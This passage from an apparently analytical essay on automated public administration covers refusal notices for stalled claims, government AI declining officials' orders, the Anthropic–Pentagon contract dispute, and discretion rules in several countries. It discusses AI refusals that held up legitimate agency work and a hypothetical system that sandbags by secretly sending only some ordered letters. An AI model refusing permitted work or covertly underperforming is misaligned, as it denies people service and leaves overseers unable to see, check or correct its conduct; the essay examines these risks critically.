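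Treating a case as lapsed also assumes that the person was inactive. They may have sent a reply that the system failed to record, or the agency may have written to an old address. They would normally point this out by asking for a review, which the Finnish rule excludes. An agency that copies the rule should at least let people reopen a case by showing that they did respond or never received the request.

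Finnish Customs' corrections unit uses a customer's silence differently in some cases that need individual consideration. An official first assesses the case, and the customer can comment on the proposed decision. If no objection arrives by the deadline, the software may confirm the proposal. Much less depends on the silence here because an official has already looked at the merits.

### What a defensible refusal must contain

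Existing procedural safeguards mostly apply to decisions. *Fair Procedure in Informal Adjudication* (Asimow 2023) proposes good practices for American agencies that decide cases without a formal hearing, including notice, a chance to submit evidence, a statement of reasons and some form of administrative review. These practices suit denials well, but a refusal to decide may not trigger them because the agency can truthfully say it has not decided anything yet. An agency therefore has to build protection into the refusal itself, which requires five things.

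The applicant must learn promptly that the system has stopped and that the claim is still undecided. A notice that says only "pending" is not enough, because the word also describes a file that someone is working on.

The notice should give a reason, identifying the fact or fault that stopped the case in enough detail for the applicant to respond. The German Act requires written decisions to state the main factual and legal reasons, but it exempts automated ones if the circumstances do not call for an explanation. That exemption would be a poor model for refusals, because the applicant often has the missing information. An agency may have to keep its fraud checks secret, but it can still tell an applicant which deposit it is asking about.

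The notice has to state the specific next step and make clear whether the applicant or a named office must take it. If the software has broken down, the notice should not ask the applicant to "try again later", because resolving the failure is the agency's job and the applicant is the person least able to do it.

The claim keeps its original date, and no time limit runs against the applicant while the agency's own system is blocking the claim. German law similarly does not treat a late challenge as a person's fault if they missed the deadline because an authority left out reasons it was required to give.

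The notice states a default outcome, which is what will happen to the claim if nobody has acted by a given date. The right default depends on who would suffer from a mistake. Provisional payment makes sense for a small grant that someone needs for food, because the state can bear the loss more easily than the applicant can bear the wait. A permit to import infectious material should not be granted provisionally, so the better default is to keep the application open and allow the applicant to go to court from a stated date.

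All this would be excessive for trivial matters, and Asimow himself gives the example of a forest ranger deciding who gets the last campsite. For a benefit or a licence the extra cost should be small, because a program that can detect that it has stopped can usually send a letter about it. If the law allowed the applicant with the funeral money to explain the deposit, the letter might read:

> We received your application on 3 March. On 5 March our software stopped processing it because it found a deposit of R2,000 in your bank account on 20 February and could not determine whether this was income. Nobody has decided your claim. The district office must decide it by 2 April. You can send or telephone an explanation of the deposit until 26 March. Your application date is still 3 March. If the office has not decided by 2 April, we will start paying the grant, backdated to 3 March, and continue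 until it decides.

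## Should a government's AI system be able to refuse an official's instruction?

Software can stop work on a citizen's claim, which makes the citizen wait. It can also decline an order from the agency that runs it. Suppose a manager at a benefits office tells the system to send denials tonight to all 4,000 applicants with unfinished files, and to leave out the reasons the law requires. If the system declines, the 4,000 claims stay open.

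The refusal in that example helps the applicants, but a refusal could easily hurt them. If the manager had ordered the system to pay 4,000 overdue grants and it had refused because it misapplied a rule, the applicants would have gone without their money. Whether refusal is desirable therefore depends on the grounds on which the system may refuse, who chose those grounds, and who can overrule it.

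### The civil servant's duty

The law often expects human officials to resist an unlawful order. US federal law protects civil servants from reprisals for refusing an order that would require them to break a law, rule or regulation. Section 63 of Germany's Federal Civil Service Act (*Bundesbeamtengesetz*) makes officials personally responsible for the lawfulness of what they do. An official who doubts that an order is lawful must tell their immediate superior without delay and, if the superior stands by the order, must go to the next level up. If that person also confirms the order, the official must carry it out and is no longer responsible for it. But if the order violates human dignity, or requires a crime or regulatory offence that the official can recognise as one, the official doesn't have to obey and remains responsible if they do.

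So a German official has a broad duty to object and a much narrower duty to refuse. That is a useful model for software, since an objection causes the agency little trouble if someone can answer it quickly. But the comparison with a civil servant fails in several ways.

The threat of losing their job or going to prison gives an official a reason to think before obeying a criminal order, but it doesn't work on a program. An official also knows things that nobody typed into a computer, such as that their manager has a target to meet by Friday. A program has only the information it receives, so a manager could get it to send real denials by describing them as a test run.

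The number of separate decision-makers also matters. A minister who wants human staff to issue 4,000 unlawful denials needs enough people who are willing to write them, and some of those who object may go to a union or a newspaper. A single model running in every office may comply everywhere or refuse everywhere.

The most awkward difference between a civil servant and a commercial AI model is the source of their judgement. The state trains civil servants, who work inside its chain of command, whereas a private company's choices largely determine which requests a model tends to decline. Voters cannot remove the people who made those choices.

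### Four checks and an override

Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, a position paper for the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents, ask how engineers should build machines that decline commands. They think a machine that always obeys may be unsafe. They also think it irresponsible to build one that declines without giving reasons, or one that people can never overrule. Their machine puts a command through four checks:

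1. Feasibility: can the machine do it at all? A household robot with a flat battery cannot fetch a sandwich.
2. Safety: would it endanger the user, anyone nearby or the machine? A robot guide dog told to "go" should stay at the kerb if a driver is running a red light.
3. Norms: would it break a law or an ethical or social rule? A robot taxi declines to make an illegal U-turn.
4. Efficiency: does the machine have something more important to do, or is the task another machine's job? A cleaning robot leaves a spill that another robot is due to clean.

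If the command fails a check, the machine refuses it and explains why. The user can then try to override the refusal, and the machine reconsiders the command. Checking every command would be slow, so one version of the design runs the checks only when something triggers them, such as a command that interrupts a task already under way.

Whether the user can succeed depends on the grounds. The first two columns of the table show Slavkovik and colleagues' answers, and the third adds a comparable instruction from a benefits office.

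| Ground for refusal | May the user override it? | Comparable instruction in a benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Not feasible | No | Pay a grant into an account that the bank has closed |
| Unsafe for the user | Yes | Open a file that may infect the official's own computer |
| Unsafe for the surroundings, including other people | No | Send a woman's new address to a violent former partner |
| Unsafe for the machine | In an emergency | Run tonight's payments on a server that is close to failing |
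| Unethical | Yes | Word letters so as to put people off appealing |
| Antisocial | Yes | Send reminders at three in the morning |
| Illegal | Yes | Send denials without the reasons that the law requires |
| Inefficient | In an emergency | Stop urgent payments to produce a routine report |

The machine must give a different kind of reason for each ground for refusal. If a task is not feasible, it must supply a record of what it tried and what happened. A refusal on safety grounds needs a safety analysis, and one on efficiency grounds needs an account of which duties come first. If the command would break a norm, the machine must identify the norm and explain why it exists. Slavkovik and colleagues want a justification that shows why the machine could not have decided otherwise.

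In return, the user must show they have the authority to override and must agree to accept liability. If the disagreement is about law or ethics, the paper also calls for a structured dialogue between user and machine.

This duty to give reasons would suit a government office well. A manager who reads that the 4,000 letters lack the reasons an applicant needs to appeal can check whether that is true and fix the letters, but one who reads only "request declined" will probably look for a way round the software.

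### Accepting liability for an illegal order

Slavkovik and colleagues' position on illegal commands is hard to accept in a public office. Because they view machines as tools that extend a person's will, they conclude that a person should be able to make a machine break a norm if that person understands what will happen and assumes liability. This works fairly well in their example of a taxi passenger who needs an illegal U-turn to reach a hospital and can pay the fine.

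Even if the manager accepts liability for 4,000 unlawful denials, the applicants still have no money and no reasons for the decisions. Officials get their powers from the law, and none has a general power to authorise breaking it, even if they are willing to take the blame. The manager may also lose little money by accepting liability, if the agency pays any damages from public funds.

The paper's discussion of safety contains a better principle, which is that an operator may not override a refusal that protects nearby workers, because those workers cannot consent to the risk. Benefit applicants have not consented to the manager's order either. By the paper's reasoning, a manager should not be able to override a refusal that protects them from an illegal order just by accepting liability.

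Abolishing the override would also be a mistake, because the software may be wrong about the law. Under the German procedure, a superior who confirms a doubtful order is standing by its lawfulness, and a court can later decide whether that was right. An override in a public body could similarly require someone with authority over the legal question to state in writing that the instruction is lawful, and why. That is different from agreeing that the instruction is illegal and offering to bear the consequences. If the instruction is plainly a crime, no one should be able to authorize it. Real emergencies mostly fit this scheme, since an official who uses emergency powers granted by statute is acting lawfully.

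### "Must not refuse"

In the United States, the argument about refusal became one about contracts, starting with a dispute between Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts. The department had used a special government version of Claude since March 2025, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025, it told Anthropic to remove all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing surveillance law had not been written with AI in mind.

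On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic declined. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and by 3 March the department had designated it a supply chain risk.

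The disputed restrictions were promises by the customer. Anthropic could not technically enforce them on the government version or directly see how the department used it. The dispute was therefore mostly about what the department could agree to do, and only partly about software refusing instructions.

On 6 March, the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the federal government, released a draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Under the draft, the government would have a licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose", and the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" on the basis of the vendor's "discretionary policies". The law firm Burr & Forman, in *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026), describes the draft as following the government's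 break with Anthropic. The timing suggests a connection, although the draft does not mention the company.

It was not entirely clear which refusals the ban covered. A model may decline because of its training, because a separate filter blocks the request, or because the vendor's terms forbid the use. The draft's next sentence said that the ban did not require the vendor to retrain the model or change its weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour. A vendor would presumably have had to switch off a filter, but it is hard to say what it should have done about a refusal that came from training. The word "discretionary" also left room for refusals that the law required. If the benefits manager ordered denials without reasons, a vendor could have argued that the software was following a statute and that the licence covered only lawful purposes.

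Industry criticised the draft heavily, and GSA published a revision on 17 June. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, found that the revision dropped both the ban on refusals and the "any lawful purpose" licence. The new licence covered only the purposes in the contract and the commercially available functions needed to fulfil it. Under that wording, a model that declines certain requests from every commercial customer could arguably decline them from the government too, because that is the product the government bought. Pullin and colleagues also advised contractors to record cases where models declined queries relevant to government work, as evidence in case anyone later questioned the contractors' compliance.

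GSA issued the final clause on 28 September as a class deviation, a policy that applies before formal rulemaking. It took effect on 19 October for new GSA solicitations, and MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that a public comment period will follow. None of the changes that law firms and the trade press describe in the final text restores the ban on refusals. But the government kept other means of control. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the law firm Wiley, notes that the clause takes precedence over any conflicting vendor policy or terms of service. The government may also suspend use of a model "at any time", according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, whereas the June draft had allowed a suspension only until the vendor fixed the problem.

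Vendors must also make reasonable efforts to have their models prioritise accuracy and objectivity. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said this leaves a little room for an official to try to "force the hand of a vendor" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). He still thought the final text much less open to political misuse than the earlier drafts.

### Two courts on the Pentagon's decision

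Anthropic challenged its designation under two statutes in two courts, with opposite results. On 27 August the California court ruled mainly for the company. It found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it due process. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The court added that the department was free to choose any vendor.

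On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court relied partly on evidence that Claude had declined researchers' questions at one agency. It found that the department could reasonably fear that lives would be lost if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The designation did not require hostile intent by the supplier. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals the court cited.

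On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

American law protects a civil servant who refuses to break the law, but while the appeals ruling stands, a model's tendency to refuse can help justify excluding its maker from defence contracts. The California ruling protects a vendor that criticises the government, but neither ruling gives a vendor the right to sell the government a model that declines orders.

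### A check on abuse or a vendor's veto

One argument for refusal is that large abuses of power have needed many people to carry them out, some of whom refused, and that replacing officials with AI could remove this check. Anthropic makes this argument in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. It wants Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that an illegitimate seizure of power requires, and to decline to help even if Anthropic asks. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, argued the same month for a "hard line against AI abuses within democracies", in an essay that became part of the court record.

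In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues want designers to build AI agents that decline to break the law for the people they serve, and they worry particularly about agents that do government work. A state that replaces law-abiding staff with software that follows any order has removed a safeguard without anyone voting to remove it. Slavkovik and colleagues add that the person giving the command may simply have made a mistake.

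Hegseth objected to Anthropic holding a veto. Voters can remove a government that orders something foolish, but they have no say over what a company's model will decline. Anthropic replied that it accepted the department's authority over military decisions, had never objected to a particular operation, and had offered to help the department move to another supplier. A vendor that the customer can replace has little veto power, and Hegseth himself said that he had many others to choose from. The reply is weaker for a benefits agency that has built its whole operation around one model. If changing supplier takes a year, a refusal blocks the agency in the meantime, whatever the contract allows.

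The identity of the vendor matters less if the refusal rests on a public law. A legislature passed the statute against denials without reasons, and a court can decide whether the software applied it correctly. A company's policy against some lawful use has neither feature, so Hegseth's objection has much more force against refusals based on a vendor's own policy than against refusals based on law. The objection partly applies to Anthropic's two restrictions, since the company wanted to prohibit some surveillance that might be lawful. Anthropic also claimed that the model was unreliable for the purpose, which is a separate and more ordinary reason that any manufacturer might give for limiting the use of a product.

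Another objection is that software repeats its legal mistakes. A model that misreads a regulation may hold up a whole programme, whereas a clerk who makes the same mistake holds up only the files on one desk. Even an accurate system could be wrong in most of its refusals if unlawful instructions are rare. Suppose officials give it 10,000 instructions a year, of which 10 are unlawful. If it refuses 9 of the unlawful ones and 1 per cent of the lawful ones, about 100 of its roughly 109 refusals will be errors.

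With these invented figures, the case for letting the software refuse depends on how quickly mistaken refusals can be cleared. If a government lawyer can clear each one within an hour, the 100 errors take about 100 hours of work, which may be worthwhile to stop 9 unlawful orders that could each affect thousands of people. But if clearing a refusal takes months, the same software could paralyse the agency. The figures support letting the software stop and object if someone who can settle the legal point reviews the objection quickly. They also weigh against letting the software make the final decision, except in the clearest cases.

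Refusals have already held up government work that nobody suggested was improper. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which declined some of its prompts. The California court found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem once it knew, and found no evidence in the record of malice or even negligence. Still, the agency had to wait for a company to make changes before it could do its job, which is the harm that concerns opponents of refusal. A safeguard designed for the general public probably needs adjusting before an agency with specialist duties relies on it.

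### Open refusal and covert poor work

All of these arguments depend on the official knowing that the system has declined. A system might instead appear to comply but do the work badly. AI models can deliberately underperform in tests, a behavior researchers call sandbagging.

In a benefits office, an AI system that secretly did its job badly would be worse than one that obeyed or openly refused. If the system doubts a manager's order to send 4,000 denials and secretly sends only 2,500, the manager will believe the job is done. Some applicants will receive an unlawful denial while others in the same position do not, for no reason anyone could defend in court. Nobody can override the refusal or check its legal grounds, because nobody knows it happened.

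An agency could test whether the way a task is described affects the quality of the system's work. It could give the system the same files under two descriptions, for instance as a drive to pay overdue claims and as a drive to close doubtful ones, and compare how many it handles correctly. If the system handled 90 files in 100 correctly under the first description and only 60 under the second, the agency would know that the description was affecting the work, though it would not know the cause.

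Developers' published rules favour openness, though they differ in emphasis. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the foundation is faithfulness to human intent, and that models should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of what people want, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight. Honesty and transparency is another of the Model Spec's five values, and a model that hides a refusal by deliberately doing poor work falls short of it.

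Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should be open about declining and should not hand over a weaker result while pretending to have done its best, but it does not always have to give its reasons. Withholding reasons may be sensible when a member of the public wants help with something dangerous, but it falls short of what Slavkovik and colleagues require, and it would serve a public body badly. A manager who learns only that the system will not send the letters cannot tell whether the obstacle is a statute, a company policy or a fault. The manager would need to correct the letters if it is a statute, call the vendor if it is a company policy, and call a technician if it is a fault.

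## May discretion be left to an automated system?

A program that follows every lawful instruction still needs a way to choose when the law allows more than one outcome. Countries disagree about whether software may make that choice alone. Germany's general rule forbids it, while Austria's parliament approved a law in autumn 2026 that probably allows it. Part of the disagreement arises because "discretion" covers several things.

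### Is it income, and should the agency pay anyway?

Whether the R2,000 that relatives sent for a funeral counts as "income" is a question of interpretation, and a court can find that the agency got it wrong. If the regulations said that the agency "may" overlook a gift, the agency could also choose whether to pay even if the money was income.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a similar distinction in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). If a lieutenant tells a sergeant to take his five most experienced men on patrol, the sergeant has to use judgment, because nobody can apply "most experienced" mechanically. Dworkin called this discretion in a weak sense. He also used "weak" for decisions that nobody can reverse, such as an umpire's ruling on whether the runner or the ball reached the base first. If the lieutenant says to pick any five men, the sergeant has discretion in the strong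 sense, because his orders contain no standard that settles the choice. People can still criticise him for choosing stupidly or out of spite.

Deciding whether the deposit is income takes discretion only in the weak sense, but deciding whether to pay anyway takes it in the strong sense if the statute gives no criteria. Many statutes fall between the two. Under a rule that an agency "may disregard a gift in cases of hardship", the agency must interpret the vague term "hardship" and then, if it finds hardship, decide whether to disregard the gift.

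Kenneth Culp Davis, an American scholar of administrative law, used a broader definition in *Discretionary Justice* (1969): officials have discretion whenever the effective limits on their power leave them free to choose between courses of action, including doing nothing. The word "effective" extends the definition to choices that the law forbids but nobody checks. An official who records the funeral money as wages because it is nearly five o'clock has discretion in Davis's sense if no one will ever check the file.

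Davis's definition helps identify who has power, while the narrower legal one is better for judging whether a choice was lawful. Both are needed for software, because a programmer who decides how large a gift the system will ignore has a great deal of discretion in Davis's sense, though perhaps none granted by statute.

### What national laws permit

The table compares general rules on full automation and applies them to a statute that lets the agency overlook a gift. The entries for Italy, the Spanish region of Aragon and the United Kingdom follow Ferrari Zumbini.

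| Legal system | General rule | Could software alone decide to overlook the gift? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Another law must permit automation, and there must be neither discretion nor a margin of assessment | No |
| Aragon | No automation where a decision needs subjective criteria | No |
| Italy | AI may only support the official who decides | No, though it could propose an answer |
| Finland | The matter must need no case-by-case consideration, or an official must already have given it | Usually only after an official has considered the gift |
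| Austria (law approved in 2026) | A regulation must list the type of case, which must be suitable for automation | Probably, if the authority has settled in advance which gifts to overlook |
| Sweden | An authority may make decisions automatically | The general Act does not prevent it |
| United Kingdom | No general ban, but courts can find a policy too rigid | Yes, if someone with an unusual case can still get a hearing |

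The German rule, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, refers to two kinds of latitude in the text from the federal justice ministry (Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz). *Ermessen*, or discretion, is a choice about the consequence. A *Beurteilungsspielraum*, or margin of assessment, exists where the authority makes the final decision on how a vague term applies, for example when examiners mark a state examination. A vague term does not create such a margin by itself, because German courts normally review an authority's reading of a statute in full.

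This leads to an odd result for the funeral money. Section 35a would keep the question of paying anyway for an official, even if the answer were obvious. It would not necessarily keep back the question of whether the deposit is income, which a bank check is quite likely to get wrong. The test depends on the legal character of a question and takes no account of how hard the question is. (A German benefit claim would in practice come under the Social Code, which has its own rule about when an official must handle the case.)

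Finland's test comes closer to measuring difficulty. Under section 53e of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2023, the test is whether a matter involves anything that needs case-by-case consideration. That could be a vague term or doubtful evidence as well as a choice of outcome. If an official has already considered those points, software may finish the decision, as it does in some Finnish customs cases. The weakness is that the authority itself judges in advance which matters need consideration, so an agency under pressure to save money might conclude that cases involving gifts never need it.

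Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act of 2017 lists automation as one way of making a decision, alongside decisions by one official or by several together. It does not specify which decisions are suitable for automation. An authority must still act objectively, have a legal basis and normally give reasons, so the limits come from those duties and from the law on each subject. Swedish agencies are therefore free to automate sensibly, but an applicant has no clear rule to cite when an agency automates too much.

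### Austria's change of course

Austrian procedural law has required a human to approve every written decision, even when a machine produces thousands of them. On 23 September 2026, the National Council, the lower house of parliament, passed a law to relax this requirement (APA-OTS, *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren*, 2026). The upper house approved it on 8 October (APA-OTS, *KI in Verwaltungsverfahren*, 2026). The law takes effect once the official law gazette publishes it.

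The government's bill, Parlament Österreich's *Bundesgesetz, mit dem das Allgemeine Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz 1991 und das Verwaltungsstrafgesetz 1991*, adds a section 18a with these conditions for full automation:

1. The highest authority in the field lists the permitted types of case by regulation. Where it has not done so, the deciding authority may make its own list.
2. The facts, the legal questions and the state of technology must make the type of case suitable.
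3. The authority must keep a "determining influence" over the process. This requires a system whose working is sufficiently traceable, a documented test phase, the ability to intervene and continuing checks.
4. The decision must state that it is fully automated.

The section does not exclude discretionary decisions. According to Parlament Österreich's *Erläuterungen*, the notes to an earlier draft from March 2026, some room for choice does not in itself rule out full automation. The notes cite legal writers who think full automation works best where the administration can fix in advance, by regulation or internal instruction, how it will use that room. Heute's *KI statt Beamte*, citing the technology site heise, reports that the law passed in September also covers cases with discretion or a margin of assessment.

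Ministers have described a narrower use. Alexander Pröll, the state secretary for digitalisation, told a parliamentary committee that only mass decisions such as similar funding applications would qualify, and that individual building permits would not. A ministry official added that AI would not weigh evidence, according to APA-OTS's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2026). The bill contains none of these limits and leaves the list of cases to regulations, which a later minister can change without a vote in parliament. Süleyman Zorba, a Green member, objected that the law allows automated decisions without setting rules for them. He has a point about discretion, since "suitable" is a vague term that the authority is the first to apply.

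If the promises are kept, Austria would divide the funeral case between official and software quite differently from Germany. An official would have to find out what the R2,000 was for, because that requires weighing evidence. Software could then decide whether to pay anyway, provided the authority had already decided which gifts to overlook.

Anyone who receives a fully automated decision of this kind can object within two weeks. The objection cancels the decision, and a human has to make a new one. The March draft would also have let people opt out of automation at the start of a case, but the June bill dropped that option. People will therefore have to notice the label on the decision and object in time.

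### When a fixed rule is unlawful

According to Ferrari Zumbini, British public bodies may use algorithms in discretionary decisions unless a specific rule or some other legal duty prevents it. But a court may find that an overly rigid algorithmic policy fetters the body's discretion. A public body unlawfully fetters its discretion when it applies a fixed rule even though the law requires it to consider the individual case.

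The leading authority is a 1970 House of Lords decision. The Board of Trade could give grants towards industrial equipment, but its policy was to pay nothing for items that cost less than £25. British Oxygen, which had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each, lost its case. The judges accepted that a body that receives a great many applications may adopt a policy so precise that it looks like a rule, as long as it remains willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

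A policy written in code can meet that standard. Suppose the agency has discretion to overlook gifts, and its software ignores gifts up to R500 and denies the claim if they exceed that amount. The applicant who was given R2,000 for a burial has something new to say. If an official reads the explanation and can depart from the R500 limit, the agency has a lawful policy. If the form has no space for an explanation, or nobody reads what applicants write there, the agency is not listening and has probably fettered its discretion.

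The applicant's complaint is that the statute entitled them to have their circumstances considered, and the agency cannot answer it by showing that it treats everyone above R500 alike. Equal treatment would answer a complaint that a neighbour with the same deposit got paid. A human clerk with strict orders to apply the R500 limit would commit the same fault. The clerk might at least ask a supervisor about the funeral, whereas an automated system would refer the case to one only if someone had programmed it to.

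Fettering is the wrong ground for challenging a decision about whether the money is income. If the program counts gifts as income and the regulations do not, the decision contains an error of law, and an exceptions desk would not correct the error for people who never contact it. If the program applies the regulations correctly, the agency has no power to relax them. A lawyer therefore needs to know which question the software was used to decide before choosing a ground of challenge.

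Austria's approach depends on fixing choices in advance, which looks like fettering discretion by design. The right to object may make it acceptable, at least by British standards, because anyone with something new to say can reach an official without having to prove that the software was wrong. That right doesn't help a person who misses the two-week deadline for objecting.

### The people who set the numbers

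An agency that fixes a choice in advance still makes that choice, but earlier and for everyone at once. Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described this shift in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), drawing on Dutch agencies for student grants and traffic fines. In a street-level bureaucracy, an official meets the applicant and decides. In a screen-level bureaucracy, the official fills in fields and the program guides or limits the decision. In a system-level bureaucracy, the program decides routine cases, and the remaining staff mostly build it, run it and answer questions about it. The important choices are then made by the lawyers and programmers who turn the statute into code, whom the applicant never meets and a caseworker may not know by name.

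Ferrari Zumbini gives the example of a hospital waiting list. Ranking patients is discretionary because it means balancing severity against other factors, and a public body that automates the ranking has to give each factor a weight. Some invented figures show how much this can decide. Patient A scores 0.9 for severity and 0.2 for time already spent waiting. Patient B scores 0.5 and 0.9. If severity counts for 70 per cent and waiting for 30 per cent:

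- A scores 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69
- B scores 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.62

With a 70 per cent weight on severity, patient A goes before patient B. If the two factors count equally, A scores 0.55 and B scores 0.70, so B goes first. The order switches when the weight on severity falls below about 64 per cent. Whoever chose 70 per cent rather than 60 therefore decided which patient goes first, probably without having either in mind and possibly without knowing that the choice was theirs to make.

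Her other example is a town that hires a company to redesign its bus routes with an algorithm. The program needs a goal, such as shorter journeys, lower costs or wider coverage, and one of these may move a stop 900 metres away from the people who use it. If the company delivers a single plan, a technician has in effect made a political decision. Ferrari Zumbini suggests that the town ask for several plans that weight these goals differently and choose one itself. This remedy is easy to apply and would work for benefits too. Before setting the limit for gifts, a minister could see how many people would lose the grant at R300, R500 and R1,000.

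In a 2019 article, Matthew Young, Justin Bullock and Jesse Lecy introduced the term "artificial discretion" for AI that assists or replaces officials in discretionary tasks. They propose comparing it with human discretion task by task, which is a practical way to decide where to use AI. AI may handle more cases, cost less and make better decisions, but it raises concerns about fairness, whether managers can control it and whether the public will accept it. The term can mislead, though, because it suggests that the system exercises the discretion, when somebody at the agency or its supplier may have chosen the cut-off it applies, such as 70 per cent.

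Machine learning makes it hard to identify who exercised discretion, let alone who should answer for it. If an agency trains a model on ten years of its own decisions, nobody sets a weight for severity by hand. The model's weights reflect what past officials did, including any habits that broke the rules, and the choice of those ten years. Part of the discretion has therefore moved to people who have left the agency and never knew they were setting policy.

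### How eCAT closed off a line of reasoning

Software can also limit officials who formally make every decision themselves. Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, describes the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool, or eCAT, which US disability examiners must use when they first decide a claim. The Social Security Administration's regulations set out five steps, and eCAT takes examiners through them on a series of screens:

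1. Is the claimant working above a set level?
2. Is the impairment severe?
3. Does it match one on an official list?
4. Can the claimant still do their past work?
5. Can they do any other work?

The tool then generates a standard explanation of the decision, which becomes part of the record that judges read if the claimant appeals.

At the fifth step, examiners use a set of medical-vocational rules that combine a person's physical capacity with their age, education and work experience. If a rule fits the claimant exactly, it "directs" the result; otherwise it only guides the examiner. Rule 204.00 covers people who can still do heavy work and ordinarily supports finding them not disabled. In version 9.0 of the eCAT software, the agency blocked examiners from "inadvertently" using this rule to direct a decision, without changing the regulation.

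Talbert objects that a judge who reads the explanation will find no trace of the missing line of reasoning, and so cannot tell whether the examiner considered the rule and set it aside or never had the option. He argues that design choices of this kind can bind officials as firmly as a published regulation, for which US law usually requires public notice and a chance to comment.

The agency may instead have believed, as the word "inadvertently" suggests, that examiners were applying the rule to people it did not fit. Someone with a severe mental illness may be able to lift heavy loads all day, but a rule about physical strength cannot determine whether that person can hold a job. If that was the mistake, the change protected claimants from a quick denial without taking any lawful choice away from examiners. It was still significant, because the agency decided the question for every examiner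 at once, in a place where claimants' lawyers would not normally look.

Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed the "release" option from the recommendations that its risk tool could make about detained immigrants. Talbert cites a study estimating that releases fell by half. This is a clearer case of lost discretion than eCAT, which closed one route to an outcome that examiners could still reach by other reasoning.

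Talbert would consider formal rulemaking when officials must use a tool in decisions about legally protected interests, the tool's design limits lawful reasoning across many cases, and its output enters the official record. He would exempt small changes to the interface or to a threshold that do not materially affect results. The condition about the record seems too generous to agencies, because a secret risk score that influences officials but never appears in the file would not meet the test. Such a score is harder to challenge than eCAT.

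### Consistent rules and unusual cases

Human discretion can be very inconsistent. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), a study of American immigration judges by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, found that one judge in the Miami court granted asylum to 88 per cent of Colombian applicants and another to 5 per cent. Differences between the cases are unlikely to explain a gap of that size. A program with a fixed rule would at least decide identical cases the same way.

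A program is also easier to test than an official. Before an agency adopts a limit for gifts, it can run last year's files through several versions and count who gains and who loses. It can also change one detail, such as the applicant's surname, and check that the result stays the same. That test is harder to run on an official, who would probably remember seeing the same file before. Davis himself wanted agencies to write and publish more rules to cut back unnecessary discretion. People can read a published limit of R500 and campaign against it, which they can't easily do with an official's private habit.

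A rule applied consistently repeats the same mistake in every case of a kind its designers did not foresee. For example, an agency might have 1,000 applicants with deposits over R500, of whom 950 received wages and 50 received money for a funeral. The agency wants to deny the wage earners and pay the bereaved. A rule that denies all 1,000 makes 50 mistakes. Officials who judge each file separately, and get a random 10 per cent wrong, make 100. The rule is more accurate overall, but it wrongly denies all 50 bereaved applicants, while the officials wrongly deny about 5. An agency that reports only its overall error rate would conclude that the rule is twice as good.

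Officials can also devise solutions beyond a fixed set of options, which is a large part of what discretion is for. A caseworker who telephones the applicant can learn that the money went straight to an undertaker, and might pay the grant at once on condition that a receipt arrives within a month. Ferrari Zumbini makes the related point that it is harder to think of a solution the algorithm never proposed than to correct its errors.

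An agency can explain a denial that the law requires by citing the law. If it could lawfully have paid, it owes the applicant a reason for choosing not to. Citing its own R500 limit explains the policy, but not why the agency applied it to a funeral. An official who has to write to the applicant may notice that the reason is a poor one, but this helps only if the official reads the file and can change the result.

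The two sets of arguments apply to different kinds of cases. When thousands of cases are alike, a published rule is fairer than 50 officials each deciding in their own way. The rule becomes unfair when it also covers people whose circumstances nobody considered when writing it, so fairness depends largely on whether the agency can identify those people and send their cases to an official.

### Does a language model exercise discretion?

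Language models weaken the argument that unusual cases make automated discretion unsuitable. A conventional program cannot interpret a letter about an aunt's funeral, but a language model can read it, compare it with the bank record and write a reply that addresses the funeral. The model may also treat two applicants with identical deposits differently. Whether that is judgment or mere variation depends on what causes the difference.

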